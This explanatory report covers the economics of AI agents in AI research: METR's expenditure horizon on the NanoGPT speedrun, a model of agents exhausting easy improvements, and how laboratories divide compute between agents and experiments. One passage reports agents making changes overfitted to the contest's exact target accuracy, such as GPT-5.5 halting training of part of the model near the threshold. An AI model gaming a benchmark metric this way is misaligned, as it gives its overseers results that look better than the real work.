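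New architectures, or designs for the model's network, are much harder to check. A design that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and another may show its advantage only at a large scale. Careful reading can't establish whether a design will help a large model, so the laboratory has to pay for a large training run.

When tests are expensive, the share of ideas that work matters more than the cost of producing them. Suppose a researcher paid $600 an hour takes 40 hours to develop an idea, and 20% of her ideas work. Each of an agent's ideas costs $1,000 in inference and takes her four hours to check, and 10% of them work. If a test costs $1,000, a successful idea costs $125,000 from the researcher and $44,000 from the agent. If a test costs $100,000, a successful idea costs $620,000 from the researcher and $1,034,000 from the agent. At that test price, the researcher would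 still be cheaper if she were paid $1,800 an hour.

Agents may therefore speed up some parts of AI research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might improve rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, which would hold back overall progress. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in safety research, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

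Research is hardest to price when neither people nor agents can reliably recognise mistakes in it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with critical errors that nobody notices. A laboratory would then overestimate its acceptance rate and underestimate its cost per accepted result. More hours of checking would not help much if the checkers don't know what to look for.

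## Finding the budget at which humans become cheaper

Much AI research has no clear end point. For example, engineers can nearly always make a training program a little faster. A laboratory therefore has to decide how much to spend on an agent before giving the problem to a person.

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this decision called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the human does.

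### The two curves

To find the horizon, METR estimates how much improvement people achieve at each level of spending. It then runs an agent from the same starting point and records its best result as spending increases, including spending on tokens and on the chips used for experiments. The agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, while the human curve rises slowly but keeps rising. The horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross.

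In this invented example, a person needs $2,500 to make a program 1% faster:

| Budget | Speedup from a person | Speedup from an agent | Cost of the agent's speedup if a person did it | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.2% | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| $4,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% | $4,000 | $0 |
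| $8,000 | 3.2% | 1.7% | $4,250 | −$3,750 |

The curves cross at $4,000, which is the expenditure horizon. But a laboratory should stop the agent much earlier, because at $4,000 the agent saves nothing compared with a person. The saving is largest at $1,000, when the agent has achieved a speedup that would have cost $3,000 in human labour. METR calls this $2,000 difference the cost saving.

The cost saving is always smaller than the horizon. Before the curves cross, matching the agent's speedup would cost a person at most the horizon, and the saving is that cost minus the agent's own spending. The two are close only when the agent finds its improvements almost immediately. If this agent had reached 1.6% after $100 and then got stuck, the horizon would still be $4,000, and the cost saving would be $3,900.

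A laboratory with $4,000 should therefore spend $1,000 on the agent and $3,000 on a person. Together they would achieve about 2.4%, compared with 1.6% if the laboratory spent the full $4,000 on either one, as long as the agent's work doesn't make the person's next improvements harder to find.

METR also defines both measures formally. Let s_A(x) be the improvement an agent achieves with x dollars, and s_H(x) the improvement a human achieves. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). The cost saving is the largest value of

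(human cost of achieving s_A(x)) − x

The cost saving is a better guide to what an agent is worth, but METR finds the horizon easier to explain and to estimate.

The curves cross only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Two earlier studies found this pattern. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven open-ended engineering problems in machine learning, agents led at small budgets and people at large ones. *PaperBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. Both had to reproduce the results of published AI papers from scratch. On four papers, o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people were ahead after about 24 hours of work.

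In *PaperBench*, humans overtook o1 after 24 hours of work, which would cost $3,600 at $150 an hour. The same money would have paid for more than 100 hours of o1, at about $400 per 12-hour run, but o1 had already stopped improving. The expenditure horizon was therefore roughly $3,600 per paper, not counting chips. The true figure is probably higher, because the human scores came from the best of three people on each paper, all of whom could use AI assistants.

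If agents become better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D.

### What a 1% speedup costs in human labour

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, but they can change almost anything else about the training program. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

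The model is tiny by frontier standards, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but some of the contest's inventions also work on much larger models. METR cites Muon, a method for adjusting parameters during training that a contestant invented for the speedrun. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

Most contestants worked for themselves, so the labor cost of the records can't be calculated from a payroll. METR interviewed two of the most prolific, who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They recalled spending about 142 hours in total on six of those records, mostly on ideas that failed. The six records made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% speedup took about 14 hours of work.

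METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were well below what the contestants remembered, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and which METR rounded to $2,500.

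The two methods are not fully independent, because METR used the interviews to correct the model's estimates. METR's 95% range for the correction is 1.07 to 2.62, which implies a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The model was also unreliable on individual records, estimating seven hours for one that had taken its contestant 40.

The true human cost is probably above $2,500. One contestant spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, which more than doubles the average of 24 hours from the interviews. METR also left out the contestants' chips, but each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records. Including chips would add less than a tenth to the cost of a 1% speedup if their other records were about as large as the six.

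The $2,500 figure also applies only to someone who already knows the program. The same contestant needed about 70 hours to set his first record, mostly because he had to learn how the code and the contest worked. At $150 an hour, that comes to $10,500. A laboratory without an experienced person might see no improvement until it had spent that much, so the agent would stay ahead up to a higher budget.

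The cost of each 1% improvement stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so METR draws the human curve as a straight line. METR found this surprising, since the easiest improvements should be found first, and doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models the program behind record 78, set in March 2026, which trained the language model in about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could run many experiments at once. METR spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the models' tokens were a minor expense.

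Training times vary slightly by chance, and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. A person's work would have produced a 4% speedup for $10,000, based on METR's estimate of human costs.

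The agents probably ran their experiments wastefully, since they had all 32 chips available the whole time, while the human contestants mostly explored ideas on a single chip. But METR argues that a more efficient set-up would not raise the horizons much. A person would need $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's entire 1.5% improvement, so its horizon could not exceed $3,750 even if it ran for free. Its horizon is therefore low mainly because it found few improvements, rather than because it spent too much. A smaller bill could still increase its cost saving considerably, and the saving would approach $3,750 as the bill approached zero.

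The volunteer who maintains the contest's code reviewed ten of the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made, and would have accepted seven. He considered three of the seven good optimisations and the remaining four less useful for other models. Of the three he would have rejected, one had no effect and two were tuned too closely to the contest's exact target accuracy. GPT-5.5, for instance, stopped training part of the model once the model was very close to that target.

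The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which the agent came up with after timing each step of the training. He described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 versions of the program, largely with different combinations of the same few settings.

The changes he would accept made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speedups of 0.9% and 0.5%, which a person could have achieved for $2,250 and $1,250. If only usable work counts, those amounts are also upper limits on the two horizons, and METR's published figures are too high by at least $1,050 for each model. They also leave out the time needed to review the changes.

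### Does higher pay raise the horizon?

METR's wage of $150 an hour is low for a frontier laboratory. If people cost more, the human curve rises more slowly and the agent stays ahead up to a larger budget. METR calculated the horizons of its two best models for three human costs. The second column shows the hourly pay that matches each cost if a 1% speedup always takes 16 hours.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Hourly pay at 16 hours per 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
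|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $63 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $156 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $625 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $600 an hour, slightly less than the average Anthropic employee costs including reported stock, 16 hours of work costs $9,600. That is close to the bottom row, where Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400. The higher figure exceeds METR's stated limit of $10,000 per run, so it may rest on the assumption that the agent's curve would have stayed flat beyond that limit.

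Most of this larger budget would add very little speed. When a 1% speedup costs $2,500, a horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a speedup of 1.32%. When it costs $10,000, a horizon of $14,400 corresponds to 1.44%. Spending an extra $11,100 on the agent would therefore increase the speedup by only 0.12 percentage points.

Higher researcher pay has a larger effect on the saving. Opus 4.8 achieved its first 1.32% for $3,300. At the higher human cost, a person would need $13,200 to match it, so the agent saves $9,900. At the lower human cost, a person would also need $3,300, so the agent only breaks even.

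But this calculation assumes that the more expensive researcher works no faster than the cheaper one. If she earns four times as much and is four times as productive, she needs four hours for a 1% speedup, which again costs $2,400, so the horizon stays at about $3,300. If she is ten times as productive, a 1% speedup costs only $960, and the horizon falls to about $120. The horizon therefore depends on her pay divided by her productivity.

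METR did not compare contestants who earn different salaries, so its data do not show which of these cases is realistic. One of the two contestants said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", so skill could matter a lot in this contest. But a researcher's pay can exceed her colleagues' by much more than her productivity does, especially if the laboratory pays her to choose large experiments.

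The $14,400 figure also holds only if the laboratory can't give the work to a cheaper engineer. If an engineer paid $150 an hour can achieve a 1% speedup in 16 hours, the horizon is still about $3,300.

The estimates in the table are also fragile at the low end. Raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times as large. METR warns that the horizon becomes unstable when the two curves rise at similar rates, because a small error in either curve can then move the point where they cross a long way.

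### Why a second run does not double the gain

Even if an agent achieves more than a person with $1,000, running it twice usually won't double the gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every apple. Once the robot has cleared the low branches, running it again achieves very little.

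Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let x_A and x_H be the amounts spent on the robot and the person. The rates r_A and r_H measure how quickly each finds apples per dollar. The share of apples left on the tree is then

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only the person can pick.

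Suppose a tree has 100 apples and a robot can reach only the lowest 30. Each $1,000 spent on the robot picks 90% of the remaining low apples, while each $1,000 spent on a person picks 20% of all remaining apples. With $1,000, the robot picks 27 apples and the person picks 20. With $2,000, the robot picks 29.7, because the second $1,000 adds only 2.7, and the person picks 36. Spending $1,000 on each picks 41.6 apples, more than spending $2,000 on either alone.

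The laboratory should switch to the person when another dollar would pick equally many apples either way. Setting the two rates of progress equal gives the amount to spend on the robot first:

(1 ÷ r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ)r_H)]

This applies if the robot is the better purchase at the start, meaning λr_A is greater than r_H. In the example, the laboratory should switch to the person after spending about $600 on the robot, which will have picked 22 or 23 apples. If the person's pay quadruples and her work stays the same, the laboratory should switch after about $1,240, when the robot has picked 28. As in the NanoGPT figures, higher pay justifies spending much more on the agent, but the extra spending adds little to what the agent achieves.

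The amount in the formula is also a total across all runs by agents of the same ability. If another laboratory or an earlier run has already found some of the easy improvements, fewer remain for the next run. Record 78 of the speedrun already included some improvements from AI agents, so METR's agents probably had less left to find than if they had started from a program written only by humans.

A more capable model can find improvements that were too hard for earlier ones, so each new generation should bring another burst of quick progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect a series of jumps, although frequent releases could make overall progress look smooth. They roughly estimate that agents in early 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-studied optimisation problem, though elsewhere in the paper they say about a month.

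Some evidence fits the model well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking, and many of them were adjustments to settings. By comparison, Muon, which a person invented, cut the speedrun's time by 21% on its own.

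The speedrun's history is less conclusive. METR classified the first 77 records by how original their ideas were and found nothing deeply original in the four that credited an AI agent. But those four looked much like recent human records, most of which weren't deeply original either. People worked with the agents on all four, so it isn't clear how much the agents contributed.

The model assumes that a human discovery never creates new improvements for agents to find, although a new training method often has settings that an agent could tune. It also treats agents of equal ability as interchangeable. In METR's runs, Opus 4.8 gained most from spending a larger share of the training on long texts, while GPT-5.5 found the improvement in data loading. Running both might therefore produce larger gains than running either one twice.

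Easy improvements can still be worth a lot of money. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, found a better way to schedule computing jobs that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, according to figures that Cunningham and Shetty quote. The expenditure horizon shows whether a person would be cheaper, but it doesn't account for the value of the improvement. If a laboratory can't hire enough people and a 1% saving is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, it can make sense to spend far more than the horizon on agents.

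### Newer models and other kinds of work

METR measured only agents working alone, and people working with agents may do better than either would alone. It also tested just one small problem, on which anyone can check a result in minutes, whereas checking a new design for a frontier model may take a large training run.

Models may also have memorized the answers to a public contest. When METR started agents from a much older record, some used improvements that contestants had published later, and Opus 4.7 described these as known techniques. METR left those runs out of its main results. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after number 78, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the contest.

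The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's study does not cover the newer models Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cites Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer steps. If tokens make up 10% to 30% of the bill for this problem, using 26% fewer of them would lower the total by only 3% to 8%. A newer model would have to choose better experiments, or find improvements that older models missed, to change the result substantially.

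There is some evidence that newer models do find more. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest to improve the method that updates a model's parameters. The agents started from a program well behind the best human result. The table shows how much of that gap each model closed in its best run, and how much it could close within 24 hours.

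| Model | Gap closed within 24 hours | Gap closed in the best run | Length of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's study, and several models made large gains after the first day. Their curves may therefore flatten later than those of the models METR tested. But the agents were mostly catching up with people, and none of them matched the human record. They also started far behind it, which left many easy improvements to find. Prime Intellect does not give the cost of the runs in dollars, so its results cannot show how far the expenditure horizon has moved.

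Newer models still do poorly on some work that is hard to score. In November 2026, METR reported on a task in which models had to design new tests of AI ability, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. If an agent produces nothing useful at any budget, its expenditure horizon is zero, and even a researcher on $1,800 an hour is cheaper.

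## Dividing scarce compute between agents and experiments

An agent that costs less than a person can still be a poor use of chips, because the chips that generate its tokens could instead run an experiment, train the next model or serve a paying customer.

### Three prices for the same token

The API price is the easiest to find. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol. The running cost is what the laboratory pays for chips, electricity and buildings to generate a token. The opportunity cost is the value of the chips' best other use, which can be far higher or far lower than the running cost.

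Frontier laboratories don't publish their running cost per token, so take an invented example. A server with eight chips costs $16 an hour and generates 1.6 million output tokens in that time, which makes the running cost $10 per million. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts electricity at about 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning and running a chip, or $1.00 to $1.50 per million tokens here. If the API price is $30, another million tokens for an agent costs the laboratory very different amounts depending on what the server would otherwise do:

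| Other use of the server | Cost of a million tokens for an agent |
|---|---|
| None, because it would stand idle | $1.00 to $1.50 of electricity |
| None, because the laboratory rents it specially for the agent | $10 of rent |
| Serving customers who would otherwise go without | $30 of lost sales |
| Running an experiment | Whatever the experiment would have been worth |

More efficient software lowers the running cost of tokens but not necessarily their opportunity cost. If the server generated twice as many tokens an hour, the running cost would fall to $5 per million. But as long as customers would buy all the extra tokens at $30 per million, each million used by an agent would still cost $30 in lost sales. An hour of the server's time would bring in $96 instead of $48, so using that hour for an experiment would cost twice as much in lost sales.

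The opportunity cost of compute can change within a day. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily doubled its customers' usage limits outside peak hours to spread the load, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Agent work that can wait for off-peak hours may therefore cost a laboratory much less than the same work during peak hours.

### How scarce chips are

For most of 2026, chips were so scarce that laboratories had to give something up to run agents. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was making "some very tough trades" because it lacked compute, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips for coding and business products. Anthropic's API was available only 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, The Decoder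 reports. That is almost 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud companies typically achieve 99.99%, which would be about 13 minutes over the same period.

Chip rents also rose. An hour on one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips cost $4.08 in April, up 48% in two months. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the overall increase in chip rents that year at about 30%. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in xAI's data centres, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

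The increases continued into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates by about 30% in June, and Amazon raised some of its rates by about 20% in July, according to 潘 in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*. Nebius raised its rates for four Nvidia GPU models by another 17% to 21% in October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ*. If both Nebius increases covered the same chips, renting them cost over 50% more in October than before the June increase.

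Estimates of the total increase in rents vary widely. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the data provider Ornn showing increases since January of 35% for Nvidia's H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. But Silicon Data, another provider, had put the B200's increase at only about 20% by July. The different dates might explain part of this gap, and the market is opaque because many cloud companies don't publish what customers actually pay.

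There are also signs that the shortage may be easing. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December, brokers described AI developers reselling rented capacity that sat idle between training runs, and rents on multi-year contracts were falling. The one seller the brokers described was a start-up, so this is weak evidence about frontier laboratories. However, *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* (The New Indian Express) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the memory chips that AI servers need to stay scarce through 2027.

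A laboratory should use this week's opportunity cost of compute to decide what to run this week, but when deciding whether to hire a researcher for four years, it should give more weight to the rents it expects over that period. An agent that looks expensive during a shortage could be cheaper than a researcher over a four-year contract.

### The allocation rule

As before, let research progress depend on hours of human labour L, experimental compute E and inference compute K, with both kinds of compute now measured in chip-hours. An hour of labour costs w and a chip-hour costs r, its opportunity cost. A laboratory gets the most progress from its budget when the next dollar adds the same amount wherever it goes:

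(gain from one more hour of L) ÷ w = (gain from one more chip-hour of E) ÷ r = (gain from one more chip-hour of K) ÷ r

If one of the three is larger than the others, the laboratory should move money towards it until they are equal.

Experiments and agents use the same chips, so both of their gains are divided by r, and r cancels out:

gain from one more chip-hour of E = gain from one more chip-hour of K

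This condition does not depend on wages or the price of chips. Suppose the next $100,000 would make training 0.012% more efficient whether the laboratory spent it on staff, experiments or agents. If pay then doubles, spending $100,000 on staff buys half as many hours of labour and adds only about 0.006%. The laboratory should spend less on staff and more on compute, but it has no new reason to prefer agents to experiments, since each still adds 0.012%.

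High pay can still affect this choice indirectly if it leads the laboratory to employ fewer people. Agents that can do the work of researchers then become more valuable, and experiments that nobody has time to interpret become less valuable. The size of this effect depends on how easily agents and experiments can each replace people.

High pay is also a weaker reason to replace researchers when the laboratory can't get more chips. Suppose agents that use $200,000 worth of chips a year can replace an engineer who costs $1.2 million, and those chips would otherwise run experiments. If the laboratory can buy more chips at the same price, it can spend $200,000 of the savings to restore the experiments and still have $1 million left for more. If it can't, it saves the salary but loses the experiments until supply improves.

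The rule assumes that a laboratory can move chips easily from one use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by about 2%. The researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips, though OpenAI's figures don't show whether it was as valuable.

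### The argument for running no agents

Inference Magazine's early 2025 essay argues that automated researchers would add little until their ideas were better than those of the best human researchers. It starts from the claim that laboratories have more ideas than they have chips to test. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that people there had long lists of ideas and that ten times more compute might make work on the Gemini models five times faster.

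The essay also gives a simpler reason to expect this. Experimental chips cost billions of dollars a year, while most researchers cost no more than a few million each. A laboratory with idle chips should therefore hire people until it has enough good ideas to keep the chips busy. If it has, it can test an agent's idea only in place of somebody else's, and the agent has also used some of the chips to think of it. Inference Magazine concludes that if the agent's ideas are no better than those already waiting, "it makes sense to run zero copies".

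Suppose a laboratory's research chips can run 100 equally large experiments a month. If agents use a share s of the chips, the laboratory can run only 100 × (1 − s) experiments. The agents are therefore worth running only if they raise the average value of an experiment by a factor greater than 1 ÷ (1 − s).

| Share of research chips used by agents | Experiments left | Improvement needed per experiment |
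|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 95 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 11.1% |
| 25% | 75 | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 100% |

Inference Magazine suggests that laboratories would never use an agent's ideas if they were 90% as good as the best researchers', but would start using them at 105%. By the arithmetic in the table, even ideas that are 5% better are worth generating only if that takes less than about 4.8% of the chips.

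The same argument limits hiring, as in the earlier example of the laboratory with ten experiment slots. A new researcher's thinking uses no chips, but the laboratory has to pay her salary. If it already has more good ideas than it can test, the best choice may be to add neither people nor agents.

The essay's figures for how laboratories divide their compute probably overstate the problem. Its guess, which it calls "extremely rough", is that about 60% goes to customers, 30% to training and 10% to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between customers and research. If final training runs took about a tenth of the research half, as they did in 2024, then about 45% of all compute went on experiments and other development work. Agents that used 1% of the company's compute would then displace about 2% of that work, compared with 10% under the essay's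 figures.

### Better experiments from the same chips

Agents can help people get more out of experiments they have already planned, but the argument against agents assumes that they mainly contribute new ideas. Inference Magazine quotes a version of this reply from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected automated researchers to spend the equivalent of centuries of an engineer's time checking an experiment before running it, so that even small experiments would work the first time.

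In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month, and bugs ruin 20 of them. If the laboratory gives 5% of its chips to agents, it can run only 95 experiments, but the agents catch half of the bugs before the experiments start. The laboratory then gets about 86 valid results a month instead of 80, even though the agents contribute no ideas.

Stopping bad experiments early can save even more. Suppose 60 of the 100 experiments will fail, and agents recognise half of these by the midpoint of the run. Stopping those 30 saves the compute of 15 full experiments, three times what the agents use. But this works only if agents rarely stop an experiment that would have succeeded. The risk of doing so is serious when a new design shows its advantage only late in training or at a large scale.

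Inference Magazine doubts that early automated researchers would have enough compute to think that much, and considers Aschenbrenner's account of their abilities unfounded. It also suspects that the best people may already choose large experiments about as well as anyone could. But it accepts that progress could be much faster if agents were very cheap to run, or if they predicted experimental results far better than people do. A good prediction makes an experiment unnecessary, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit its value.

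Agents have improved a lot since the essay appeared, and OpenAI's researchers now use them for much of this supporting work. Between January and August 2026, researchers used many more tokens on technical help and on monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Attendance fell at some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues fix experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

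The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. One would expect it to fall if agents were simply taking chips from experiments. But OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so researchers might have run even more experiments without the agents. OpenAI did not publish how many of the additional experiments were useful.

### Two thousand chips per researcher

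Agents can also be worth running because their thinking costs little compared with the experiments it improves. Suppose a laboratory gives a researcher 2,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each:

2,000 × $2 × 24 × 365 = $35,040,000

The hourly price is reasonable for a large buyer, at least before the latest increases. Inference Magazine estimates that owning and running 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips costs about $1.6 billion a year, or $1.83 an hour per chip.

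If the researcher earns $1.2 million, her experiments cost about 29 times her pay. Doubling her pay would raise the combined cost by only 3%. A 5% improvement in her use of the chips would be worth about $1.75 million a year, more than her current pay.

Agents usually cost little compared with experiments. By August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. That is about $220,000 and $2.6 million a year, or 0.6% and 7% of the $35 million. The agents would therefore justify their cost if they made the median researcher's experiments 0.6% more valuable, or a heavy user's about 8% more valuable.

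But 2,000 chips is probably more than most researchers have. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If half of it went to research, and 2,000 people shared that half equally, each would have had about 435 chips, costing $7.6 million a year. At API prices, the median user's agents would take about 3% of that budget, and the heaviest users' about a third. The heaviest users' experiments would have to be about 50% more valuable to justify that cost, or about 13% more valuable if the true cost were a third of the API price.

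Higher chip rents wouldn't change these percentages much as long as token costs rise with them. The size of the experiments matters more. If an agent uses $1,000 of inference to plan a $2,000 test, the test has to become 50% more valuable to justify the expense. For a $200,000 test, a 0.5% improvement is enough. The argument against agents is therefore strongest for small tests, such as METR's NanoGPT runs, where tokens often made up 10% to 30% of the cost.

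### What spending shares reveal

The link between a laboratory's spending shares and how much each input matters follows from the allocation rule, as Cunningham and colleagues show. Let R be research effort, the combined effect of all the inputs. Input i has price pᵢ, and the laboratory uses an amount Xᵢ of it. A laboratory that achieves its chosen R at the lowest possible cost buys each input up to the point where

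pᵢ = μ × (gain in R from one more unit of i)

The number μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort, and it is the same for every input. A dollar therefore adds 1/μ to research effort wherever the laboratory spends it.

To get input i's share of total spending, multiply both sides by Xᵢ and divide by the sum of the same expression over all inputs. The μ cancels out. If doubling every input doubles R, a result known as Euler's theorem makes the remaining sum equal to R, so

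share of spending on i = (gain in R from one more unit of i) × Xᵢ ÷ R

The right-hand side is the elasticity of research effort with respect to input i, meaning the percentage by which effort rises when that input alone rises by 1%. If agents account for 5% of research spending at a laboratory that minimises its costs, 1% more agent work should raise research effort by 0.05%.

Agents can be as good value as experiments even when they receive a small share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $25 million on staff, $70 million on experiments and $5 million on agents. Raising agent work by 1% costs $50,000 and adds 0.05% to research effort. Raising experiments by 1% costs $700,000 and adds 0.7%. In both cases, each additional 0.01% of research effort costs $10,000. The share doesn't show how much the laboratory would lose without any agents, because the first tokens may have been worth far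 more than the last.

Douglas guessed that ten times more compute would make Gemini research five times faster. If so, each 1% increase in compute speeds up research by about 0.7%, and compute should make up about 70% of research spending. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, compute made up 75% and 72% of combined spending on staff and research compute. The similarity could be a coincidence, since Douglas was giving an impression of one programme at a different company.

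Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when a laboratory doesn't minimise its costs, its budget reflects what it believes each input is worth. Those beliefs can be wrong, but they are informative because the people who set the budget know more than outsiders do.

### OpenAI's 100-fold increase

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. This is the best public figure on compute for agents, though OpenAI cautions that adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

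The company did not publish the starting or ending share. Since a share can't exceed 100%, the starting share six months earlier must have been at most 1%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would fit the statement, as would a rise from 0.5% to 50%. In the first case agents would barely affect the supply of chips for experiments, while in the second they would take half of it.

Researchers' reported usage suggests the true figure was nearer the low end. If 2,000 research staff each used an average of $3,000 of inference a day at API prices, the total would be about $2.2 billion a year. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 goes to research, agents would take about 9% of that half at API prices, or 3% if the running cost is a third of the API price. The average and the number of staff are guesses, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Cunningham and colleagues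 also think inference probably still takes a small share of research spending compared with staff and experiments.

According to the announcement, agents' token use inside OpenAI grew only about 22-fold over the same six months, which is hard to reconcile with the 100-fold increase. If total research compute didn't shrink, the compute used for coding inference must have grown at least 100-fold, more than four times the growth in tokens. Researchers may have switched to larger models that need more compute per token. The token count may also include other departments, such as sales, where usage grew more slowly. Or OpenAI may have moved some coding inference from chips reserved for products to chips reserved for research, which would raise the share without any increase in use.

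Cunningham and colleagues take the 100-fold increase as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. If OpenAI had divided its compute perfectly at both dates, the elasticity of research effort with respect to this inference would also have risen about 100-fold. But OpenAI moved its chips so quickly that it probably wasn't dividing them perfectly throughout. It may have used agents too little in January because its researchers hadn't yet learned to work with them, in which case the agents' value rose less than 100-fold.

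By July it may have been using agents too much. If researchers can run agents without a budget, they have a reason to continue as long as the next token helps them at all, even when an experiment would make better use of the chip. Agents' share of compute would then overstate their marginal value.

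## Whether research labour and experimental compute can replace each other

Cheap agents could give a laboratory almost unlimited plans, code and analysis, but its chips still limit how many experiments it can run. Adding agents will keep speeding up research if better thinking can replace some experiments. But if every idea needs about the same amount of testing, the chips will soon be fully used, and extra agents will add almost nothing, however little they cost.

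The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input, such as research labour, replaces another, such as experimental compute, when their relative price changes. Two inputs are gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

### How the elasticity affects research effort

The usual formula for two such inputs is the constant-elasticity production function:

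F = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, E is experimental compute, and L is research labour, including the thinking of both people and agents. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ). Doubling F may speed up progress by less than a factor of two, because people and agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

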